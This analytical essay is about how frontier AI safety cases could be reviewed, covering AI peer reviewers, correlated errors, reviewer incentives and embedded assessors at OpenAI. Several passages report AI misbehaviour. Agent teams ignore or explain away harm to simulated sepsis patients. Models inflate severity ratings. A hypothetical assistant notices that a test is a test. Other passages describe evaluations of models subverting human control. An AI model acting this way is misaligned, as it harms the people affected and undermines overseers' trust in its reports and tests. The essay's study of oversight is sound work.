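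These are good results for a few minutes of computing, and the newest models would probably do better. But a volunteer who gave the wrong model a one-sentence request would have found 12% of the errors instead of 61%, and could not easily have known how many were missed.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 of them, for about 30 cents per paper, and all the systems together found 93. The other seven were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something whose absence a careful reader should notice, such as one paper's statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. This weakness matters a lot for safety cases because the developer chooses what to include. Google DeepMind's case did not even define severe harm.

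AI reviewers also find some natural errors, which planted errors may not resemble. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 expert scientists judged AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. One expert noted that only one reviewer, an AI, questioned a paper's contradictory description of a device's protective coating.

AI has probably made the less demanding parts of safety-case review, such as checking the logic, following up citations and comparing published tests, very cheap. A model could plausibly have detected that Anthropic's two published accounts of its staff survey differed, but it could not have had access to METR's private correspondence with the company.

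### The cost of checking AI findings

Someone still has to decide which criticisms are right. Maintainers of open-source software already do a lot of this work. Daniel Stenberg, for example, leads curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations. People used to send the project AI-written reports of crashes that never happened, in functions that did not exist. The project stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026, according to the slides for Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026).

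Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that the invented reports had almost stopped by spring. The maintainers now get a flood of mostly accurate reports instead. Each takes hours or days to assess, and the better ones take longer. Many are duplicates, because people run the same tools. The maintainer of another project, HAProxy, has received reports of the same flaw several days in a row, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*.

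In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) gives the maintainers' verdicts. Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

The false-alarm rate was therefore 9% if any real fault in the code counts as a correct report, and 89% if only security flaws count. Safety cases present the same difficulty. An AI reviewer may correctly point out that most of a developer's tests overlap, but somebody has to work out whether the top claim still holds. Low false-alarm rates on planted errors are weak evidence of how well AI makes that judgement.

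Human checking has also limited Anthropic's wider search for flaws in open-source software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the company's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers. These figures come from a critical analysis by VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, and they make progress look slower than it was. Anthropic counts 629 flaws as patched, including the 217, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), and many of the reports were recent. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) shows that the ledger had only 2,096 unfixed flaws marked as reported in early September, so more than half of the 4,866 had been listed for two months at most.

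There is still a backlog of unchecked flaws. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had 37,966 candidate flaws, and outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them. The firms judged 94.2% of those to be real, a figure that includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic calls human checking the bottleneck. The models' severity ratings were also inflated. Garrity found that among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

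Stenberg's slides quote an estimate from the company Contrast Security in which an AI scan of one large program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at half an hour each would cost about $128,000, roughly 400 times as much as the scan.

An open call for safety-case reviews could produce a similar imbalance. Litvak's best system made about 51 comments per paper. If 1,000 volunteers each submitted that many, the organiser would have 51,000 comments, and one person spending half an hour on each would need more than 12 years to check them. Most would be repeats, since Litvak found that running the same model several times uncovered no further errors. Checking the comments from one run would take about 26 hours, and the other 999 runs might add very little.

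AI can help sort reviews. Zubeldia and colleagues had models from three companies judge whether each review had found each planted error, and their judgments agreed 93.5% of the time. But those models were given a list of the planted errors, and nobody has a list of the errors in a real safety case.

### Verdicts that nobody worked for

AI also makes it easier to submit a verdict without studying anything. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, were almost entirely AI-generated, even though the conference forbade this. Anonymous volunteers would have less to lose than those reviewers, who had been chosen for the job and had reputations to protect.

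Scores were also higher in the AI-written reviews, averaging 4.43 compared with 4.13 in the human-written ones. Reviewers who rely on AI may differ from those who don't, so the models may not fully explain the difference. Still, if AI-written reviews of safety cases leaned towards approval, each additional one would make it easier for an unsound case to pass.

Organisers cannot simply discard reviews that look machine-written. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that at ICML 2026, another machine learning conference, the form for rating reviews gave the lowest score to any that appeared fully AI-generated. That rule discourages careless copying, but it would also penalise a volunteer who checked every point and had a model write the review, and it would miss one who disguised an AI-generated review they had never read.

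### How many reviewers a thousand are worth

Suppose that n reviewers each score a safety case, that their errors all have the same variance σ², and that any two reviewers' errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of their scores has variance

σ² · (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

If the reviewers were independent, this would be σ²/n. The number of independent reviewers whose average would be equally precise, known as the effective number, is therefore

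n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between errors | 10 reviewers | 100 reviewers | 1,000 reviewers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

If the correlation between reviewers is 0.2, 1,000 of them provide about as much information as five independent reviewers. The effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so another million reviewers would add almost no information.

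The formula describes averages and is only a rough guide to majority votes. Suppose four in five safety cases are straightforward, and 80% of reviewers judge them correctly. The rest are deceptive, and only 29% of reviewers judge those correctly. Overall, a reviewer is right about 70% of the time, and the correlation between reviewers' errors is about 0.2. A majority vote of 1,000 reviewers would get nearly every straightforward case right and nearly every deceptive one wrong, for an accuracy of 80%. A majority vote of five independent reviewers, each right 70% of the time, would reach 84%.

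At the extreme, the 140 or so reviewers who study the case in the cheap-study example would all copy the same model's answer. If that model were right 70% of the time, the majority would be right 70% of the time instead of 96%.

Different models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial agreement between pairs of models even on questions that both got wrong. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of such questions. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so better models may not be more independent reviewers.

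Polling many models can even be less accurate than asking one good one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of the 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. A model's confidence isn't a reliable way to catch these shared errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a small test of 46 difficult science questions in which all four models got the same six questions wrong and tended to be confident in the wrong answers they shared.

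None of these percentages can go straight into the formula. When reviewers can only vote "approve" or "reject", two wrong verdicts on the same case are always identical, so the relevant measure is how often reviewers are wrong about the same cases. If two models are each wrong 20% of the time, they would both be wrong on 4% of cases if their errors were independent, and on 7.2% if their errors had a correlation of 0.2. Nobody appears to have measured this overlap for safety cases.

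Shared errors do less damage when the organiser pools findings instead of counting votes. In the Colombian test, 98.4% of the questions got a correct answer from at least one of the 15 models, but many of those answers were lost in the vote. Litvak's systems together found 93 errors, 22 more than the best system found alone, because a finding counted even if only one system made it. This favours the view that one careful reader is enough, if somebody can tell which finding is correct.

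Pooling AI reviewers doesn't remove the correlation between their misses, though. In Litvak's main comparison, seven in 100 errors escaped all 11 systems, compared with about one in 6,500 if the systems had missed errors independently.

### When everyone sees the same expert opinion

Reviewers who form their own views can still lose their independence if they all see the same expert verdict, such as an AI review published beside the safety case. Kawamura and Vlaseros studied this in *Expert Information and Majority Decisions* (2017), using groups of 7 and 15 at the University of Edinburgh. Each group voted on which of two boxes held a prize. Every member had a private hint that was right 65% of the time, and the whole group saw a public hint that was right 70% of the time.

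If everyone had voted by their private hint, the majority would have been right 80% of the time in groups of seven and 89% in groups of 15. Using the public hint well would have improved on this very slightly, but members would have had to stick with their private hint at least 94% of the time when the two conflicted. They did so about a third of the time.

The majority followed the public hint in 98% of decisions in groups of seven and in every decision in groups of 15. The groups of 15 were therefore right exactly as often as the hint, and they did significantly worse than groups of 15 that never saw one. The difference was not significant for groups of seven.

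Sixty rounds of practice hardly changed this behaviour. More than half of the participants greatly underestimated how much more accurate a group becomes by combining its members' private hints. Those who understood this had little reason to act on it, since a few dissenting votes could not change the result.

Following an expert makes sense if the expert is good enough. In this model, where p is the accuracy of a private hint and n is the size of the group, all members should follow the public hint only if its accuracy is at least

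R/(1 + R), where R = (p/(1 − p))^((n + 1)/2)

The threshold is 92% for the groups of seven and 99.3% for the groups of 15. It is so high because a dissenting vote in a group that mostly follows the expert matters only when many other members have also received contrary hints. Seven contrary hints from others plus one's own are strong evidence against an expert who is right 70% of the time.

AI reviews of safety cases are unlikely to be 99.3% accurate, so a group of 15 reviewers should not simply adopt one. But this conclusion assumes that the reviewers' private hints are independent. If all 15 have read only the developer's summary, they have little to add, and following a good AI review might be their best option.

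### Teams of AI agents

A volunteer might also give a safety case to a team of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), with one agent managing the rest. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that agents in teams left safety problems for others to deal with, even though the economic reasons for free-riding don't apply to agents, which give up no free time to do the work.

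The main task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. A team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model, did the task, and a single agent did it for comparison. The agents were supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. Srinivasan and colleagues typically ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five models.

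The programs built by teams caught fewer sepsis cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model, about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less for the other two.

Another AI model then read the agents' transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams were less likely than single agents to do each of these three things. Agents in teams often stayed within their assigned piece of the program, and when they saw harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as somebody else's job. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility.

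The table gives the percentage-point gain in sepsis cases caught over the ordinary team, and how much of it the three behaviours explain statistically.

| Arrangement | Gain | Explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 (not significant) | 74% |
| Team with a named safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 | 6% |
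| Team with both a lead and a specification | 32 | 62% |

The manager made one of the eight coders the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The written specification worked differently. It seems to have made agents' decisions more cautious, but it did not lead them to test more. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system.

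The evidence for diffusion of responsibility is weaker outside this task. When agents built a program to recommend news articles, teams again did worse on safety, by 3 points with Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points with the other models. But the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Srinivasan and colleagues used only Claude models and chose both programming tasks because earlier work had found that teams did worse on them.

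None of the agents was reviewing a safety case, but a volunteer using agents to review one could easily split up the work the way the manager did. If each of eight agents gets one branch of the coding assistant's safety case, each may review its branch competently without noticing that every branch relies on the same 40 simulated break-ins.

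## Arrangements that get reviewers to do the work

Naming a safety lead made the AI teams more careful, because one agent was then responsible for the whole program. Organisers of human review can do something similar, and can also offer money and credit. The best choice depends on why reviewers are not doing the work, since a reviewer whose vote hardly counts needs a different remedy from one who cannot see the evidence.

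### Small panels that are paid

If reviewers have too little influence to bother studying the case, the simplest remedy is to appoint fewer of them. *Information Acquisition in Committees* shows that a panel has a best size, and that once enough candidates are available, having more makes no difference. In one of its examples, studying makes each member right 85% of the time, and the effort is about 7% as bad as the harm from a wrong decision. The best panel has three members and is right about 94% of the time. The organiser in this model chooses the size only to get the best decision, ignoring the members' effort.

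The paper also finds that a slightly worse decision rule can get more reviewers to read the safety case. Suppose a panel is one member too large for everyone to have a reason to do the work. That member could skip the reading and report that the case is unsound. This would do little harm, because a baseless report changes the decision only when the evidence is nearly balanced and either decision is about equally good. The organiser can announce that the panel will sometimes block a release on one fewer adverse report than the evidence calls for. A baseless report might then block a model that is probably safe, so the member would rather read the case. Some decisions get worse, but the panel gains a reader, which is worthwhile if studying the case takes little enough effort. The promise would be hard to keep, because the organiser would occasionally have to make a decision that everyone knew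 was wrong.

Reviewers can also be motivated with pay. A flat fee can attract reviewers, but they keep it whether or not they read the case. *Appointed learning for the common good* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada, 2022) proposes a way to reward effort that nobody can observe, when the truth comes out too late to base pay on it, or never. It ties pay to the margin of the vote. Committee members vote in secret, and in the simplest version they all receive a bonus if the vote is unanimous. Members who have found the right answer will agree, so any extra study makes the bonus more likely.

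In their example, a right decision is worth 1 to each member, and being right with probability 1/2 + x costs 2x² + 3x³, so certainty costs 0.875. The marginal cost of accuracy rises to 4.25 at certainty, so a bonus of 4.25 is just enough to make full study an equilibrium. But a committee of five also has another equilibrium, in which each member is right only 74% of the time and the committee about 89%. Without a bonus, the same formulas give 58% and 64%.

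With that bonus, full study is the only equilibrium in which all three members of a committee behave alike. If the three decide for a population of 1,001, everyone else pays about 1.3% of what a right decision is worth to them. The bonus cannot work for a committee of one, because a single vote is unanimous whether or not the member has studied.

I would not use this scheme for safety cases as it stands.

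Reviewers can easily reach unanimity if they all follow the developer's summary. Three reviewers who each expected the others to approve could collect the bonus for unanimity without opening the safety case. Gersbach and colleagues rule this out by assuming that members who have learned nothing vote as if by separate coin tosses and that collusion is difficult.

### Audits and embedded assessors

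Paid reviewers still need access to the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) proposes that outside experts verify developers' safety claims using model internals, governance records, staff interviews and other private material. It grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI. Level 2 is its near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's word. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at level 4, and levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

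Under the proposal, an audit's conclusions would lapse when their main assumptions stopped being true. For example, if the coding assistant's developer gave it better software tools, the finding that it could not break into a utility might no longer hold. Auditors would also disclose financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies could not shop for a lenient auditor, and wait out a cooling-off period between audit and industry jobs. The proposal leaves open who should pay auditors, but it calls for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the company under audit.

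Outside audits are about to become more common. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments signed in September 2026. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January, so the companies may choose their auditors before those standards exist.

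OpenAI had already tried having outsiders work inside the company. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose what it redacted.

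The November 2026 agreements are larger. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six for four months. If all six work full time, that is 24 person-months, six times the effort of the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project starting in early December.

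| Assessor | What it examines | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether their reasoning would give them away | It needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees say |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by reward | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
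| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Some of these terms improve on the summer pilot. Under Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes, OpenAI cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI and will report which access requests OpenAI refused. It will also give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

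### How much control the developer keeps

Critics object that OpenAI still decides too much. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that the company often approves the assessors' staff, chooses which employees the assessors may speak to, and sets different terms for each group. OpenAI has a fair reason to screen assessors for security risks and conflicts of interest. Its control over which employees they speak to is more worrying, because corresponding with employees greatly improved METR's reviews of Anthropic.

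Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none had access to the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Both statements appear in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to provide access comparable to an employee's, but Transluce itself says it does not have this.

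The narrow scope may matter more than the missing Slack account. thezvi notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments. Safety cases often depend on such practices. For example, Anthropic's biological filters failed to run on some platforms for almost a year, and a team that only tested models could have missed the failure.

Redaction makes a favourable report weaker evidence that a safety case is sound. Suppose half of all cases are unsound and assessors find the flaw in 80% of those. If assessors publish everything they find, the chance that a case is unsound falls from 50% to 17% when its report lists no flaw. If the developer removes half of the flaws found, and readers cannot tell when, the chance falls only to 38%. Apollo's right to say that a redaction weakened its conclusions makes up much of that difference. Some earlier arrangements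 were stricter. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account.

The developer can also gain influence through the timing of publication. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. A delay is reasonable for a working attack, which a criminal could copy, but harder to justify for a gap in an argument, particularly if the model goes on sale in the meantime.

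### Giving each volunteer a definite job

The few appointed reviewers may know nothing about a specialised subject such as pump controllers, but an open call can reach someone who does. To keep volunteers from leaving the work to one another, the organiser can divide the safety case into claims and assign named volunteers to each.

Assigning each reviewer a specific assumption prevents gaps as well as free-riding. Suppose a case rests on ten assumptions, one of which is false. If ten reviewers each check an assumption at random, the chance that somebody checks the false one is 65%, compared with 100% if each checks a different one. Some volunteers will drop out, however. If only 60% finish, assigning one reviewer per assumption gives a 60% chance of checking the false one, and assigning three gives 94%.

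Naming more readers also gives each one an excuse to wait for the others. In the volunteer's dilemma, with a benefit of 100 points and an effort of 8, a single named reader always does the work, while three identical readers all leave it undone about 2% of the time. That small risk is worth taking for protection against dropouts. Publishing the list of names and finished checks should help too, because the petition experiment suggests that people work harder when they expect others to.

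Uninformed votes need a different fix, and the experiments suggest that letting people abstain is not enough. An organiser could make "no view" the default answer for every claim and accept any other answer only with evidence attached. For the pump controllers, that evidence might be the catalogue entries a reviewer compared, and for a rerun break-in it would be the code and the full log.

Requiring reviewers to show their work is only useful if somebody checks it, especially now that an AI model can write a plausible account of a test that never took place. Checking a random sample saves time but requires a large penalty for faking. Faking the work saves a reviewer 8 points of effort. If the organiser checks one submission in ten, a reviewer caught faking must lose at least 80 points, or ten weeks' work in the running example. If the organiser checks half, 16 points is enough. A volunteer's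 public credit may be worth 16 points but is unlikely to be worth 80.

Credit rewards reviewers even when their work does not change the decision. It should go to people who finish a check, including those who find that a claim holds up, because credit for signing up would attract people but produce little checking. A published record of who checked what would also address the complaint from *Nature*'s trial that open reviews counted for too little.

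Requiring developers to answer comments makes each comment more likely to have an effect. Suppose a reviewer values a week of their time at 8 points and getting a real flaw fixed at 100, and a week's work gives them a 20% chance of finding one. The week's review is worth an expected 1 point if developers act on 5% of valid comments and 10 points if they act on half, so only the higher rate justifies the work. The requirement should cover only comments that identify a claim and supply evidence, with duplicates grouped together, or developers will spend their time answering machine-written complaints. Someone independent also has to judge the answers, because a developer can reply to every comment without changing anything.

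### Paying for right verdicts

An organiser who wants a vote could pay for accuracy directly. Suppose each reviewer receives a bonus B for a right verdict, on top of the value M that they place on a right decision by the group. Studying raises their chance of being right from one half to x, so it is worthwhile if

(x − 1/2)(pM + B) ≥ c

On a very large panel, the pivot probability p is close to zero, and the condition becomes

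B ≥ c/(x − 1/2)

When c is 8 and x is 0.7, the bonus must be at least 40 points. On smaller panels, members' influence gives them part of the incentive to study. The table assumes that M is 100 and gives the smallest bonus that keeps every member studying if the others do.

| Reviewers | Chance that one vote decides | Smallest bonus | Panel right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% | 0 | 78% |
| 7 | 19% | 21.5 | 87% |
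| 13 | 8% | 32.1 | 94% |
| 1,001 | Almost 0% | 40 | Almost 100% |

The bonus is large because a guess is right half the time. If 8 points represent a week's work, a right verdict must earn 40 points, or five weeks' pay. Someone who reads nothing would collect two and a half weeks' pay on average, so an open call with this bonus would attract many guessers. Paying 20 points for a right verdict and charging 20 for a wrong one creates the same incentive, and guessers earn nothing on average. But few volunteers would sign up for a review that might fine them.

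A flat bonus for correct verdicts, however large, also fails to make reviewers study if most cases are sound. Suppose 90% are. A reviewer who approves everything is right 90% of the time, while one who studies each case and follows a 70% accurate judgement is right only 70% of the time. Even after study points to a flaw, the case is still about 79% likely to be sound, so approving it is more likely to earn the bonus. To make study worthwhile, the organiser would have to pay nine times as much for a correct rejection as for a correct approval, about 200 points against 22.

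All this assumes that the organiser eventually learns who was right, which seldom happens with safety cases. If the objective is to keep the chance of catastrophe below one in ten million a year, several years without a catastrophe provide almost no evidence about whether the developer met it. Nobody finds out what a model would have done if the developer withholds it.

### Rewards that do not depend on the final truth

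The organiser can plant flaws in copies of the case, so that it knows some of the answers in advance. It tells reviewers that it has done so and rewards those who find enough of the flaws. Suppose there are five, and a careful reader has a 70% chance of catching each one, while a skimmer has a 10% chance. If the pass mark is three, the careful reader passes 84% of the time and the skimmer less than 1%. A reward of about 10 points is then enough to justify 8 points of effort. That reward is a quarter of the bonus for a right verdict, because a skimmer is much less likely to pass by luck than to guess the verdict.

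AI weakens this test. Given a one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted in astrophysics papers. At that rate, a volunteer who pasted the case into a model would pass about 70% of the time. Omissions would make better test items because models find them harder to notice, but they are harder to plant fairly. Reviewers may also stop reading once they have found five flaws. The organiser has to make sure that no planted mistake reaches the decision-maker.

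A bounty pays for a confirmed flaw, so nobody has to reach a verdict on the whole case. The rarer flaws are, the larger the bounty must be. If one case in ten has a fatal flaw and a careful reader finds it 70% of the time, a lone reader needs a bounty of about 114 points to justify 8 points of effort. If ten such readers compete and only the first to report the flaw wins, each needs a bounty of about 800 points, or 100 weeks' pay. Most of them would still earn nothing, and the organiser would learn little about the claims they had found to be sound. A modest fee for each documented check, plus a smaller bounty, suits a safety case better.

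Whoever judges a bounty also decides which flaws count. In 2025, OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new vulnerabilities in two models whose weights it had released. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, praised the invitation but asked who decides what counts as evidence and which risks are worth addressing. It was unclear which vulnerabilities OpenAI already knew about, and participants need to know that before spending time on one.

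Peer prediction needs no confirmed answers because it compares reviewers with one another. In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013), the computer scientists Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a version for people who each judge several similar items. Two reviewers score points for agreeing on the same claim, minus the rate at which their answers agree on different claims. Reviewers who approve everything gain nothing, since they agree just as often on different claims as on the same one.

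Suppose half of the claims are sound, and the two reviewers are right with probabilities 1/2 + a and 1/2 + b. Their average score is

2ab

If two reviewers are each right 70% of the time, they agree 58% of the time on the same claim and 50% of the time on different claims. Their score is the difference, 0.08, so the organiser must pay 100 points per unit of score to cover 8 points of effort on a claim. If one reviewer guesses, the score is zero whatever the other does, so a panel on which nobody studies the claims is also an equilibrium. Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that, under their assumptions, the equilibrium in which everyone works and reports honestly pays reviewers the most.

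One of those assumptions is that only the truth makes reviewers agree, but AI can make them agree too. Two volunteers who copy the same model's answers always agree on the same claim. If the model marks half of the claims as unsound, they score 0.5 and earn 50 points each for no work, while two honest reviewers earn 8. Peer prediction also penalizes the engineer who spots what everyone else has missed, whom an open call is meant to find. It might suit dozens of routine citation checks, but it is a poor way to reward a search for defeaters.

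### Discussion before the verdict

Reviewers could also pool what they know before deciding. *Information Acquisition in Deliberative Democracies* (Domènech-Gironell, Lorecchio and Tejada, 2024) adds free public discussion to Martinelli's model, in which people choose how much to learn. In this version, everyone shares their findings honestly, believes what they hear and then votes. Discussion has two opposite effects. Some people learn less because they can rely on others, but anyone who does learn has more influence because the rest copy them.

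There is always an equilibrium in which one person becomes the expert and everyone else follows. The expert in effect decides alone, so the size of the panel no longer discourages them from doing the work. The result may be better or worse than a vote without discussion, depending on which of the earlier cost curves applies. On the 200x² curve, a lone expert does better than a silent panel of 1,001 (75% against 65%), while on the 1,000x³ curve the panel does better (89% against 68%).

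Discussion does not always lead a group to rely on an expert instead of sharing the work. For some cost functions, there is still an equilibrium in which everyone learns equally. The majority then reaches the same decision as it would have without discussion, but everyone now agrees with it, which may make the decision easier to defend.

The weak point of group discussion for a safety case is that volunteers may trust the most confident speaker, and a developer's employee can sound like an expert. Collecting each person's written findings before the discussion opens would stop volunteers from copying one another's findings and show who had brought evidence. People might still do less work if they know a discussion is coming, so the organiser could admit only those who had finished their assigned check.

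### Combining private access with an open challenge

Appointed reviewers and volunteers can each catch problems the other group misses if they look at different things. In a combined design, a body other than the developer would appoint and pay three reviewers, who would see the private evidence and publish a list of the case's assumptions, marking the ones outsiders can check. Three named volunteers would check each marked assumption, for a fee on completion and a bounty for confirmed flaws. There would be no general vote. The appointed reviewers would sort the volunteers' reports, and the developer would have to answer every confirmed flaw in writing before releasing the model.

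Suppose the coding assistant's case rests on ten assumptions, one of which is false, and volunteers can check six of them. The appointed reviewers have time for five checks and catch a false assumption 80% of the time when they check it. Each volunteer has a 60% chance of finishing, and those who finish catch a false assumption half the time. These figures are invented, but they show which parts of the design matter most.

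| Arrangement | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|
| Appointed reviewers alone | 40% |
| Assigned volunteers alone | 39% |
| Both, with the appointed reviewers checking the four private assumptions and one public one | 74% |
| The same, but sorting reports uses up the time for the fifth check | 71% |
| The same, and the reviewers wrongly dismiss a fifth of valid reports | 64% |
| The same, and the developer withholds the evidence on two private assumptions | 48% |

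The combination achieves nearly the sum of the two separate figures because the groups hardly overlap. Sorting the reports loses little as long as the reviewers judge them well. The largest loss comes from withheld evidence, which no number of volunteers can make up for.

In this example, a volunteer who maintains pump controllers would see from the published list that all 40 simulations used one old controller model. An appointed reviewer might find in the transcripts that the assistant had remarked that the utility looked like a test. Both might miss that the developer had switched off a safeguard on another platform, unless the appointed reviewers could also inspect operating records and talk to staff the company had not chosen.

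If the appointed reviewers work for four weeks each and the 18 volunteers for two days each, the whole review takes about 19 weeks of labour, slightly more than the review of Google DeepMind's case. It could be finished in a month if the developer hands over the evidence on the first day. The developer might still write a careful reply to a confirmed defeater and release the assistant anyway, so the appointed reviewers would need the right to publish their disagreement before the release, without the developer being able to edit it.
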